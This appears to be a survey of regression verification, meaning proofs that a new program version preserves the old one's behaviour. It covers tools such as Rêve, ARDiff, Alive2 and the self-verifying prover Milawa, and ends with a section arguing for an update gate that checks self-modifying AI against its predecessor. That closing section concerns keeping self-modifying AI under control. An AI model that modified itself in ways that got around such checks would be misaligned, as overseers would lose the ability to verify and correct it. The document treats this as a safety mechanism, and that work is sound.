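Dickerson and colleagues point out that neither the 2011 nor the 2013 work gives an algorithm for building products automatically. Researchers are still looking for ways to automate proofs of refinement. *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (2025) aims to reduce refinement relations to ones that cover all pairs of runs.

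## Finding the proof automatically

Once a tool has aligned two programs, it still needs an invariant. A person supplied the one for the loop pair, but Felsing and colleagues leave this step to a solver. Their tool, Rêve, puts a placeholder wherever a proof rule needs an invariant and lists every requirement the placeholders must meet for the proof to work. The solver then looks for formulas that meet them all.

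### Horn clauses for the loop pair

Rêve writes the requirements as Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a rule with any number of conditions and one conclusion, such as "if A and B hold, then C holds". If the conclusion is "false", the conditions must never all hold at once.

Rêve's loop rule gives five clauses for the loop pair. Here c is fixed at 3, and Inv is the placeholder for the coupling invariant. Every row except the first also has Inv(n, i1, s1, i2, s2, t2) as a condition.

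| Situation | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Inv(n, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Both loops continue | i1 < n, i2 < n | Inv(n, i1+1, s1+3·i1, i2+1, s2+t2, t2+3) |
| Only the old loop continues | i1 < n, i2 ≥ n | Inv(n, i1+1, s1+3·i1, i2, s2, t2) |
| Only the new loop continues | i1 ≥ n, i2 < n | Inv(n, i1, s1, i2+1, s2+t2, t2+3) |
| Both have stopped | i1 ≥ n, i2 ≥ n, s1 ≠ s2 | False |

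The solver may choose any formula for Inv. The invariant from the product program, "i1 = i2, s1 = s2 and t2 = 3·i2", meets all five requirements. The first two rows are the steps of the earlier proof. The next two can't apply, because i1 = i2 means the loops stop together. The last can't apply either, because s1 = s2.

With the faulty edit, which updates t before adding it to s, the first row gives Inv(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for n = 1. The second then gives Inv(1, 1, 0, 1, 3, 3), where the old sum is 0 and the new one is 3, so the last row gives "false". No formula can satisfy the clauses, and the solver returns this chain of steps as a counterexample. Felsing and colleagues prove that such a counterexample always corresponds to a real difference between the programs. RVT lacks this guarantee because its uninterpreted functions can cause false alarms.

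The solver may also run forever, for example when no formula it can express satisfies the clauses. Rêve's solvers look for invariants in linear arithmetic, which allows multiplying a variable by a constant but not by another variable. They can express t = 3·i but not t = i·c, which is why c had to be a fixed number.

### How often Rêve succeeds

Felsing and colleagues tried Rêve on 32 pairs of programs, each pair totaling 16 to 53 lines of code. They used two solvers, Z3 and Eldarica, and gave each up to ten minutes per pair. They also ran RVT for comparison.

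| Tool | Equivalent pairs proved, out of 23 | Different pairs refuted, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| RVT | 8 | 0 |
| Rêve with Z3 | 4 | 9 |
| Rêve with Eldarica | 20 | 9 |

With Eldarica, proofs took between 1.7 and 27.4 seconds and refutations between 1.4 and 28.1. Z3 refuted every non-equivalent pair in under two seconds but rarely found a proof. RVT proved one pair equivalent that Rêve could not, in which a function passes the result of one recursive call as an argument to another.

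One of the 20 proofs needed manual help. The old version counts the decimal digits of a number by dividing it by 10 until nothing is left. An optimised version handles four digits per pass and replaces most of the divisions with comparisons. Rêve couldn't match one pass of the new loop with four of the old one, so the researchers unrolled the old loop by hand. Eldarica then found an invariant in 11.3 seconds. Part of this invariant is that the old version's number always equals the new version's number divided by 10 and rounded down while the loops run.

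A simple invariant always exists for some kinds of edit, such as renaming a variable, shifting its value by a constant or changing its sign. The same is true when both versions have the same loops and branches and each piece of code is equivalent to its counterpart.

### Merging the clauses for two programs

The solver may miss a linear invariant that would be enough if the clauses describe each program separately. *Relational Verification through Horn Clause Transformation*, by De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, gives an example with two programs. One uses recursion to add the numbers from 1 to x, and the other multiplies x by y using a loop that adds y to a total x times. If x is at most y, the sum can't exceed the product.

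A solver that treats the programs separately has to infer that the first returns x(x+1)/2 and the second x·y, and linear arithmetic can't express either formula. De Angelis and colleagues rewrite the clauses so that one placeholder describes both computations. The solver then needs only the linear fact that, at each step, the first program adds at most y and the second adds exactly y. The rewriting doesn't change whether the clauses have a solution, so a proof or a counterexample for the new clauses also settles the original question.

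Rêve's rules pair loops with loops and function calls with function calls, so they don't help with this example. Merging the clauses works here because it doesn't depend on how the programs are written. In experiments on small programs, merging often let solvers settle cases they couldn't settle before.

### Comparing summaries of every path

Symbolic execution offers another way to compare two versions. For each path through a program, a tool records the condition for taking it and the result it gives, both in terms of symbolic inputs. Joining these records with "or" produces a summary of the program. For the payment pair, with balance b, request r and amount paid p, the summaries are:

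```
old:  (r <= b and p = r)  or  (r > b and p = 0)

new:  (r <= b and r <= 100 and p = r)
      or  ((r > b or r > 100) and p = 0)
```

An SMT solver looks for values that make one summary true and the other false. It might return b = 200, r = 150 and p = 150, which satisfy only the old summary. If no such values exist, the versions are equivalent.

Each possible number of loop passes is a separate path, so most tools follow a loop for only a few passes. Differential symbolic execution, which Suzette Person and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids some of this work by using uninterpreted functions in place of code that is identical in both versions. If the edit is outside a complicated loop, the tool may not have to analyze the loop.

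Hiding identical code can also hide something the proof needs. *ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020) describes an edit that replaces the number 200 in a formula with a variable, acc. An unchanged line earlier in the program sets acc to 200, so the edit doesn't change the program's behavior. But if the tool has hidden that line, the solver treats acc as if it could have any value and reports a difference that can't occur.

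The tool ARDiff starts by hiding all the code that the two versions share. If it can't determine whether the versions are equivalent, it restores one hidden block and checks again. It tries to restore code that matters to the comparison while keeping loops and complicated formulas hidden. When the versions appear to differ, it therefore examines more of the code before reporting a difference.

Badihi and colleagues compared ARDiff with their own implementations of differential symbolic execution and of Backes and colleagues' impact summaries. The test programs included mathematical functions and code from an aviation safety program.

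| Method | Equivalent pairs proved, out of 73 | Different pairs recognised, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential symbolic execution | 35 | 27 |
| Impact summaries | 51 | 36 |
| ARDiff | 63 | 37 or 38 (the paper gives both) |

Restoring code selectively helped mainly with equivalent pairs. For pairs that differed, ARDiff did only slightly better than impact summaries, and it left almost half of them undecided.

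### Reusing the previous proof

ARDiff's main idea comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a common method for checking a single program. In this method, a verifier starts with a simplified model of the program and searches it for a path to an error. If it finds one, it checks whether the real program can follow that path. If the program can't, the verifier adds enough detail to the model to exclude the path and searches again.

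He, Yu and Cai (2018), in *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR*, use this method to check the same safety property on successive versions of a program, rather than to compare what the versions do. During each check, the verifier saves facts about each function. Suppose a function returns a + 1 when a parameter called "sign" is nonzero, and a − 1 otherwise. The verifier might save the fact that the result exceeds a whenever "sign" is nonzero. If an edit changes only the function's caller, the verifier can reuse this fact without analysing the function again.

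When the versions differ, the verifier discards its earlier results for every edited function and every function that calls one, directly or indirectly, and analyses those functions again. It reports only on the new version, finding either that the property holds or that some path violates it. A new version that violates the property therefore fails even if the old version violated it too, in which case the edit may not be the cause.

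He and colleagues tested this on 89 Linux device drivers, checking that each used locks correctly. They generated five modified versions of each driver with a tool that makes small random changes. Reusing facts cut the total time for these 445 checks from 670.4 to 460.2 seconds. It was faster on 72 of the drivers and slightly slower on the other 17. Random changes may affect different parts of a program than programmers usually edit, so the saving on real updates could be larger or smaller.

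### Partial guarantees when time runs out

A proof attempt that stops halfway usually establishes nothing. *Partition-Based Regression Verification* (Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury) divides the inputs into groups and checks one group at a time, so an interrupted run still gives a guarantee for the groups it has finished.

In one of their examples, the old program returns i if i is positive and 0 otherwise. The edit adds 1 to i at the start. This produces three groups:

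| Inputs | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| i < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| i > 0 | i | i + 1 |

The tool starts with a random input, say −1, and runs both versions on it. It then uses symbolic execution to find the group of inputs that give the same outcome for the same reason, here every i below 0. To reach a new group, it reverses one of the conditions that define the current group and uses a solver to find an input that fits. If it stops after the first group, the programmer still knows that the versions agree on every negative number.

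When the versions differ on a group, the tool reports an example input, the condition that describes the group and the edited statements that contributed to the difference. The programmer then decides whether the difference is intended. In this example, if the programmer wanted i + 1 for positive inputs and no other change, the difference at i = 0 is a regression. Tests with −1 and 1 would cover every path through both programs without revealing it.

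Böhme and colleagues tested their tool on 83 versions of programs with 20 to almost 5,000 lines, many containing faults that researchers had planted. Given five minutes per pair of versions, the tool found a difference in 21 percent more pairs than a method that explores only the new version, and took 41 percent less time on average. In Apache CLI, a library that interprets command-line options, a developer fixing one bug in May 2007 had introduced another, which was corrected 13 months later. The tool took 88 seconds to generate an input that exposed it. These results concern finding differences, and Böhme's team says they don't show that the method scales to large programs.

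*PASDA* (2023) describes a tool that combines this approach with ARDiff's. It runs the solver separately on each group of inputs, then combines the results. If they don't show whether the programs are equivalent, it restores or hides different parts of the unchanged code and tries again until it has an answer or runs out of time.

### Contracts proposed by a language model

The tools described so far search for a proof within a fixed range of formulas or paths. A language model can propose facts outside that range, but its proposals may be wrong. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write contracts for C functions and a verifier to decide whether each contract is safe to use.

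In their example, a function is meant to reduce a box's width and height by 2 each. The old version fails to reduce the height, and the new one corrects this. Another function calls it but reads only the width. For that caller, the useful contract on the old function requires the resulting width to be the original width minus 2 and does not constrain the height.

The method has three steps:

1. The model proposes a contract for the old function.
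2. A verifier called ESBMC checks that the old function satisfies the contract. If it doesn't, the model receives the counterexample, which can include the line of code and memory location that caused the failure, and tries again, up to five times.
3. ESBMC replaces the old function with the contract, runs the new function's actual code, and checks that the width is the same in both.

The contract can't make the result unsound, because the second and third steps must both succeed. The second shows that the contract allows every result the old function can return. The third shows that every result the contract allows has the same width as the new function's result. The old function's result must therefore have that width too.

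Here is what would happen with three possible contracts:

| Contract for the resulting width | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original width minus 3 | Fails | Not reached |
| Less than the original width | Succeeds | Fails, causing a false alarm |
| Original width minus 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A contract could also pass the second step by requiring something impossible of the input, because no run of the function would then have to satisfy it. ESBMC checks for this separately and reports the result as inconclusive. The guarantee still depends on ESBMC being correct and detecting every memory location that a function changes.

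To keep the task manageable in a large program, the researchers limit how many levels of calls the model has to describe. At the limit, they use a contract that allows a function to return anything and change any memory it can reach. This is safe, but it may leave too little information for a proof.

### What the guarantee covers

Charalambous and colleagues call the relation they prove safety-preserving conditional equivalence. The condition is that the old version runs safely, meaning without errors such as invalid memory access, division by zero, arithmetic overflow or memory leaks. On inputs that meet this condition, the new version must agree with the old one on the outputs the caller uses and must not introduce such an error, even one that leaves every returned value unchanged.

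Like other forms of conditional equivalence, this one allows bug fixes but doesn't require them to be correct. It also ignores runs that don't finish. And a proof for a caller that reads only the width doesn't cover another caller that reads the height.

### Results, and nine wrong labels

The researchers first measured how often models could produce a usable contract, using 51 small C programs from the Frama-C-Problems collection. Claude Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded on 36, and Kimi K2.6 on 40. Most successes needed only one attempt. Asking the models to strengthen their contracts afterwards made little difference. For Opus, 18 of the 20 contracts that the researchers could compare were equivalent to the original. This test used single programs, so it doesn't measure how many updates the method can verify.

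For that, they turned to EqBench, a public collection of program pairs labelled equivalent or not equivalent. They used its C programs, 272 pairs in all. ESBMC first compared each pair without a contract, with a limit of five minutes per query. The models wrote contracts only for pairs that ESBMC hadn't been able to decide. The totals below include the decisions made without contracts and follow EqBench's labels:

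| Method | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With contracts from Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| With contracts from Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| With contracts from Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

The one missed difference is in a pair of programs that agree on every input for which the old version terminates, so the researchers count the pair as equivalent under their definition.

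The contracts made the method more useful for finding differences than for proving equivalence. Those from Opus led to 35 more decisions, of which 26 were false alarms and nine correctly identified real differences. They added no proofs of equivalence, and more than 60 percent of the pairs were still undecided. The method was cautious, as intended, but a programmer would have to examine many harmless edits by hand.

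Some of the false alarms turned out to be errors in EqBench. Charalambous and colleagues found nine pairs labelled equivalent although their outputs can differ, and reported them to the maintainers. Another group, working at the same time, had found five mislabelled pairs. Such errors count against any tool that correctly detects the difference.

### A verdict without a proof

It would be simpler to show a language model both versions and ask whether they are equivalent. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to test how well models reason about code. For each of 2,400 pairs of programs, the model has to determine whether both programs give identical outputs for all possible inputs.

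A model can answer for every pair, including the many that ESBMC couldn't decide. But a score on such a test is an average, so even a high one doesn't show whether the answer for a particular update is right. If a model judged 99 percent of updates correctly and its mistakes were independent, the chance that it made no mistakes over 100 updates would be only about 37 percent.

The two possible answers also differ in how easily a programmer can check them. If the model's answer is "different" and comes with an input, the programmer can check it by running both versions on that input. No single run can confirm an answer of "equivalent", so a proof is most valuable there. A bad contract from the model wastes time or causes a false alarm, but a wrong answer of "equivalent" lets the regression through.

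### What still defeats the tools

Nonlinear arithmetic causes difficulty even in the loop pair, once c can vary. De Angelis and colleagues note that solvers for nonlinear formulas over whole numbers exist, but that no algorithm can decide all such formulas. Machine arithmetic adds to the difficulty because its integers have a maximum size. In one of Felsing and colleagues' simplest examples, the solver found a proof in 3.3 seconds without this limit. When they modelled the limit, the solver was still running after ten minutes, and they stopped it.

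Computers use floating-point numbers for fractions and round the result of each operation. Let c be 0.1 in the loop pair. In standard double precision, 10 times 0.1 gives exactly 1, but adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. The old and new loops therefore add slightly different terms, and their sums can differ. A programmer might accept a small error, but the contract would have to state how small, and the proof would have to track the rounding on every pass.

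Data on the heap, the memory that a program allocates as it runs, raises different problems. Two variables may refer to the same place, so a change made through one can affect the data read through the other. The versions may also store identical data at different addresses. Rêve avoids these problems by handling only whole numbers, not arrays or heap data. In *Generalized Abstract Symbolic Summaries*, Person and Dwyer build on symbolic execution for heap data to compare program behaviour. Charalambous and colleagues' tool compares side effects only when a function makes them through its pointer arguments, so it can miss a change to a global variable.

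Several of these methods, including Rêve and the tool by Böhme and colleagues, require a program to always give the same output for the same input, which concurrent programs may not do.

Large edits remain difficult too, and Felsing and colleagues don't expect Rêve to prove that quicksort can replace bubble sort. Even smaller structural changes can cause failure, as the digit-counting program showed. Charalambous and colleagues leave edits that reorder, split or merge a function's parameters for future work, though programmers often make such edits when they reorganise code.

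## Systems that already check new versions against old ones

The tools in the last section mostly ran on short benchmark programs. Engineers and researchers have also checked new versions of working software against old ones, including compilers, factory controllers, a cloud service, running servers, blockchain programs and a theorem prover. Most of these projects kept the task manageable by limiting the runs they covered, choosing programs with a simple structure, or proving one part and testing the rest.

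### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor and usually rewrites the code to make it faster. The change from the old loop to the new one in the loop pair is one such rewrite. Every compilation therefore produces a new version of the program, which hardly anyone reads.

One solution is to prove the compiler itself correct, as researchers did with CompCert, a C compiler designed for verification. In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, Lopes and Regehr consider this too difficult for large existing compilers such as GCC and LLVM, because their high-level algorithms are so hard to recover from their low-level code. Translation validation checks the compiler's output instead. It verifies only that an optimisation was correct for one particular program, as Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model*.

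Alive2, a tool for LLVM, takes a function before and after optimisation and uses an SMT solver to prove that the new version refines the old one, according to Lopes and Regehr in *Alive2 Part 1*. If refinement fails, it gives inputs that show why.

Requiring equivalence would be too strict, because programming languages leave some results open. In C, for example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is "undefined behaviour", so the compiler may do anything in that case. This lets it replace the test x + 1 > x with "true". On a processor where the largest number wraps around to the smallest, the original test would be false for x = 2,147,483,647, so the two versions would differ. The replacement is still a refinement, because C permits any result for that input.

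Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) argue that a validator that ignored undefined behaviour would raise too many false alarms to be practical. They wanted their validator, Alive2, to raise none and to run without human help, even if that meant missing some bugs. It can miss bugs because it follows loops for a limited number of passes and stops when it reaches a limit on time or memory.

To find bugs in LLVM, Alive2's developers needed programs for it to compile. With an earlier version of the tool, they had checked automatically generated functions of three instructions each, as Lopes and Regehr recount in *Alive2 Part 2*. For Alive2, they used LLVM's own unit tests. They reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time their paper on Alive2 appeared. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines what LLVM's intermediate code means. Lee and colleagues then extended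 Alive2 to cover optimisations that read and write memory, and reported 21 new bugs, ten of which had been fixed. The two counts may overlap.

These numbers show that the method finds faults in a heavily used compiler that ordinary testing had missed, but not how many remain, since each check covers one function and a limited set of runs.

### Factory controllers

A programmable logic controller is a small computer that runs a machine in a factory. It repeatedly reads the sensors, runs the program, sets the outputs and waits for the next cycle. The machine may stay in service for decades, and engineers change its software as products and parts change. Testing a change on the real machine means stopping production, and building a second machine for tests is expensive.

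In *Formal Verification of Evolutionary Changes*, Beckert, Mund and colleagues (2019) describe how to prove that new controller software keeps the old behaviour. They assume the old software has earned "trust by experience", which the proof transfers to the new version.

A controller can remember earlier inputs, so they compare whole sequences of inputs and outputs, much as reactive equivalence does. They define three relations, shown here with examples of changes that each would suit:

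| Relation | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | The same input sequence gives the same output sequence | Engineers reorganise the code |
| Conditional equivalence | This holds for every input sequence that meets a stated condition | They add a function that stays off until someone presses a button |
| Relational equivalence | Related input sequences give related output sequences | They replace a sensor that sends 1 when it detects a part with one that sends 0 |

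The condition for equivalence can also describe the machine that the program controls. Suppose two versions react differently only when the sensors report that a part is moving left and right at the same time. That can't happen in a working machine, so engineers can exclude it and prove the versions equivalent for that machine. The proof doesn't cover a broken sensor that sends both signals.

Their tool translates both versions into models, combines the models into a product and passes it to the model checker nuXmv, which proves the relation, returns a counterexample or runs out of time. nuXmv can often find the coupling invariants by itself, so the comparison takes less computation than exploring every state. The comparison is also easier because controller code rarely contains elaborate data structures or loops with complicated exit conditions.

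The proof covers only the software, whereas a test can include the motors and sensors, so Beckert and colleagues recommend doing both where possible. Their work came from a research project that ran from 2012 to 2022, according to the German research funder DFG's project record, *Regression Verification in a User-Centered Software Development Process*. The method isn't routine practice, and Beckert and colleagues describe industry as very reluctant to adopt formal methods.

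### Amazon's authorisation engine

Amazon Web Services had to replace its authorisation engine without ever stopping it. The engine decides whether a customer's access rules permit a given request. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2025) reports that it handles a billion calls per second. At that rate, a fault affecting one decision in a trillion would cause about 86 wrong decisions a day.

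A team at Amazon spent four years building a new authorisation engine that was supposed to behave the same as the old one. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code meets a formal specification of how access decisions work. They also ran both engines on production requests and compared the decisions. Amazon deployed the new engine in 2024, and the team reports that this caused no incidents and made authorisation three times faster.

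The proof applies to every possible request, but it would succeed even if the specification misdescribed the old engine. Comparing the two engines can reveal such a mistake, though only on requests that customers have actually sent. The evidence that the new engine matches the old one therefore rests partly on testing, although the volume of requests makes that testing unusually thorough. Once the specification is in place, the team can prove that later versions meet it without going back to the old engine.

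### Updating a program while it runs

Some servers must switch to a new version while running, and the new version takes over data the old one created. This can cause a fault that neither version has on its own.

Suppose a new version of the payment server limits each customer to 500 a day. It needs a running total of what each customer has received that day, which the old version never recorded. If an update at noon sets that total to 0, a customer who received 400 in the morning can receive another 500 in the afternoon. The new version would have enforced the limit correctly if it had been running since midnight.

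*Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden and colleagues, 2012) checks for such faults by merging the old code, the new code and the data-conversion code into one program. Unlike a product program, the merged program starts as the old version and can switch to the new one during a single run, at any point where the update is allowed. An ordinary verifier can then check every possible switching point.

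The programmer specifies what a user of the server should observe, for example that a value stored before the update is still available afterwards. Hayden and colleagues applied the method to updates of Redis, a widely used data store, and to several small programs written for the purpose. They used two existing tools, a verifier called Thor and a symbolic execution tool called Otter. Thor proved many of the small programs correct, and Otter could analyse every program, often in less than a minute. Both tools detected faulty updates, and on average they took about four times as long on a merged program as on a single version.

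### Upgrades on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money. Sorensen (2024), in *Towards Formally Specifying and Verifying Smart Contract Upgrades in Coq*, cites attacks on Uranium Finance, NowSwap and Nomad, each of which followed a faulty upgrade. Together they cost 241 million dollars.

*Specification is Law* (2022), by Antonino and colleagues, proposes a way to check upgrades to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A contract's creator supplies a formal specification, and a trusted service outside the blockchain installs an upgrade only if it can prove that the new code meets that specification. Antonino and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on contracts for two common types of digital token. The service checks each version against the specification, not against the previous version, so it can't prevent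 a bad change that the specification allows.

Sorensen argues that requiring a trusted third party to check every upgrade would conflict with the principle that nobody needs permission to use a blockchain. Having the blockchain check a proof for each upgrade would require a substantial redesign. He leaves the blockchain as it is and looks for a better way to state and prove how a new contract relates to the old one.

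His answer is a contract morphism, a set of functions that translate one contract's data into another's. There is one function each for the setup data, the messages a contract receives, the data it stores and its error reports. With an upgrade, we can translate from the new contract to the old one and require:

```
translate(New(state, message)) = Old(translate(state), translate(message))
```

In other words, running the new contract and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and running the old contract.

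For example, in the payment program with a log, the translation deletes the log and keeps everything else. With a balance of 100 and a request for 40, the new version ends with a balance of 60 and the log entry "Paid 40". Deleting the log leaves 60, the same result as the old version. Once the equation is proved for all states and messages, any earlier proof that the old balance never becomes negative also applies to the new one. The main benefit is that people don't have to verify each version from scratch, which takes a lot of work and gives them another chance to specify it wrongly.

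In one of Sorensen's examples, an upgrade makes a trading contract calculate with one more decimal place, and the translation rounds amounts down to the old precision. The equation must hold exactly, and rounding can break it. Suppose a trade adds the amount sent to the balance, and both are 1.5. The new contract stores 3.0, which rounds down to 3. If we round first, the old contract computes 1 + 1 = 2, so the equation fails. A contract that simply adds amounts at the higher precision therefore needs a looser relation or different rounding.

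The method covers upgrades that replace a contract outright. It doesn't yet cover contracts with their own upgrade mechanism, which would also require verifying the rules about who may change what.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own proof checker

In all these cases, people or tools outside the program decide whether a new version is acceptable. The theorem prover Milawa, a program that helps people find and check mathematical proofs, instead checks replacements for the part of itself that decides which proofs to accept.

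*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes a prover built to answer the question of who verifies the verifier. A useful prover needs complicated code to find proofs, and a bug in that code could make it accept a false statement. Having the prover certify itself wouldn't be convincing, and Davis compares this to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?" He therefore started with a proof checker simple enough for people to review and used it to approve a series of more powerful ones.

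The first checker, Level 1, accepts only proofs in which every step is an axiom, an earlier theorem or an application of a basic rule. Here is how such a proof gets from "A or B" to "B or A":

```
1.  A or B           given
2.  (not A) or A     basic rule: true for any A
3.  B or A           from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule
```

The cut rule takes "A or B" and "(not A) or C" and concludes "B or C". In this proof, C is A.

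Each step is easy to check, but proofs about real programs become enormous when every step has to be this small. A more powerful checker could accept the move from line 1 to line 3 as a single step.

### The condition for a switch

Milawa's kernel is a program of 1,700 lines, about 800 of which make up the Level 1 checker. As Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, the kernel has a command, "switch", that replaces the current checker with one the user has written. Before the kernel carries out the command, the user must prove a statement called the fidelity claim. Leaving out the lists of axioms, theorems and known functions, it is:

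```
for all x:  if New accepts x as a proof,
            then there is a p such that Level 1 accepts p,
            and p proves the same statement as x
```

The current checker has to accept the proof of this claim before the kernel switches to the new checker. The kernel then uses the new checker for everything, including checking the proof of the next checker's fidelity claim.

The claim resembles refinement. The new checker may accept proofs that Level 1 would reject, such as the one-step proof above, but every statement it accepts must be one that Level 1 could prove. It may also accept fewer statements than Level 1. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that rejects every proof would pass and be safe but useless, like the payment program that refuses every request.

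The Level 1 proof only has to exist. Moore stresses in the talk abstract *Milawa* that nobody has to generate it. It might be too large for any computer to store.

Every fidelity claim compares the new checker with Level 1, even when Level 7 is replacing Level 6. This prevents small departures from adding up over a series of updates, as they can when the relation between versions is not transitive. Suppose the current checker accepts only statements that Level 1 could prove, and that it accepts the fidelity claim for the next checker. Then Level 1 could have proved that claim too. If Level 1's logic is sound, the claim is true, so the next checker also accepts only statements that Level 1 could prove.

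The Löbian obstacle arises when a system tries to prove its own reasoning sound. Milawa avoids it because the claim being proved is about which statements have proofs, not whether those statements are true.

A new checker can't run forever either, because the kernel accepts recursive functions, including checkers, only with a proof that they stop on every input. The checker could still run out of memory, in which case the kernel stops without accepting anything.

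### Proving the fidelity claim

To justify the shortcut from "A or B" to "B or A", Davis wrote a function that takes a Level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds lines 2 and 3. He then proved that its output is well formed, has the right conclusion and passes the Level 1 checker. So whenever the new checker accepts the shortcut, a full proof exists.

More complicated techniques need an extra step. One is rewriting, which simplifies a statement by replacing terms with equal ones. He wrote a slow version of the rewriter that records what it does in enough detail to construct a Level 1 proof. He justified the fast version, which keeps no record, by proving that it always gets the same result as the slow one. This is an equivalence proof between two versions of a program.

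### Eleven levels

Davis added ten levels one at a time because the Level 1 proof of the finished prover's fidelity would have been far too large, though a single switch would have been enough in principle. Each new level had to make later proofs much shorter, and its own fidelity proof had to be small enough for the level below to check.

The table shows what each level adds, and the size and checking time of the same proof when written for each level. The proof is about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. Size is in millions of "conses", the pairs from which Lisp programs build their data.

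| Level | What it adds | Size (millions) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Basic splitting of a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
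| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Recorded rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Fast rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Fast rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining techniques | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11, though Levels 5 and 10 each took slightly longer than the level before.

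The first switch was the hardest to justify, because its proof could use only basic steps. Level 2 adds just 26 rules, but the proof of its fidelity involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. The proofs for all the levels together involved 13,563 theorems and took up 8.4 gigabytes.

No person could write proofs of that size, so Davis used the finished Level 11 prover to find them before there was any reason to trust it. He then translated the proof for each level into a form that the level below could check. If Level 11 had produced a bad proof, a lower level would have rejected it. The method that uses contracts from a language model divides the work the same way.

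### What had to be trusted at the start

The levels reduce the question of whether to trust Level 11 to whether to trust Level 1. They can't establish that Level 1 is trustworthy, so Davis relied on people to judge it. He wrote an argument that the logic is sound, and kept the Level 1 checker and the program around it simple enough for others to review. Users also had to trust the Lisp system that ran Milawa, the operating system and the hardware. He recommended checking the proofs on several computers of different designs, to reduce the risk that the same error would occur on all of them.

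A checker's mathematical definition can also differ from the program that implements it. The fidelity claim is about the definition, but the kernel runs the program, so if the two differed, the kernel might approve one checker and run another. Milawa closes most of this gap by using the same text for both. When the user defines a function, the kernel adds the definition to the logic and gives the same definition to the Lisp system to compile.

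### Verification down to machine code

Six years later, Davis and Myreen replaced much of this trust with proofs. They used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to establish three things:

- Milawa's logic is sound, so it can't prove a false statement.
- The kernel's code follows the logic.
- The Lisp system runs the kernel's code correctly.

The second result, which includes the switch command, is a proof that the kernel's conditions are sufficient, so any checker the kernel ever installs will accept only statements that the logic can prove. This covers every checker a user might write in future as well as the ten that already existed.

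The third would have been extremely difficult with an ordinary Lisp system, whose source code is typically 15 to 50 megabytes. So they built a small one, Jitawa, from 8,200 lines of verified machine code and a short unverified program that starts it. Going through all of Milawa's levels takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system.

The three results combine into a single theorem that, for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true statements as theorems. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so even with the proof, Davis and Myreen needed a test. They ran Milawa through all its levels without an error.

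They found no bug that could make Milawa prove something false, but they did find two minor ones. One was an omission in the kernel's initial table of functions. The other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists. Both were printed in the dissertation. Many careful people had read it and the kernel's code, which was written to be obviously correct. These reviewers were right that Milawa couldn't prove something false, but they hadn't noticed either bug.

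Some things still have to be trusted. HOL4 or the software beneath it could have a bug. The model of the processor covers only some instructions, and the researchers tested it against real processors. The operating system could interfere with the program, and one of the definitions in the theorem might not mean what the researchers intended.

Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen attribute their success partly to Milawa's simple logic, which closely matches the language the kernel is written in, and they expect any mainstream theorem prover to be considerably harder to verify. Milawa also has an advantage over most programs because the property that every new version must preserve fits into a short formula and stays the same from the first level to the last.

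## The argument for vetting self-modifying AI against its predecessor

Nobody has a short formula like Milawa's fidelity claim for what every new version of a general-purpose AI system must preserve. A self-modifying system, meaning one that can replace parts of its own code, instructions or learned parameters, still needs an update gate, a check that a proposed version must pass before it replaces the running one. The case for a gate that demands a proof against the old version has five premises:

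1. AI systems now produce more changes than people can review.
2. Nobody can fully specify such a system, but people have examined how the current version behaves.
3. A small edit needs only a small proof.
4. Guarantees carry over from one version to the next.
5. The edit can't change the checker.

Few authors argue outright for vetting self-modifying AI against its predecessor. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists the verification of systems that repeatedly modify themselves as a long-term research problem, but its short passage on the problem doesn't name regression verification. Richard Mallah, who contributed to the paper's first draft, raised the problem again in 2017.

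The closest thing to a direct proposal for vetting self-modifying AI this way is a post on the forum LessWrong, *safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers*. It starts from a proof that a compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles. A compiler is itself a program, so the proof also applies when the compiler compiles itself. Each generation may run faster than the last, but by induction they all compute the same function. CakeML, a verified compiler, already compiles itself. The post proposes building one that also searches large numbers of alternative programs in parallel.

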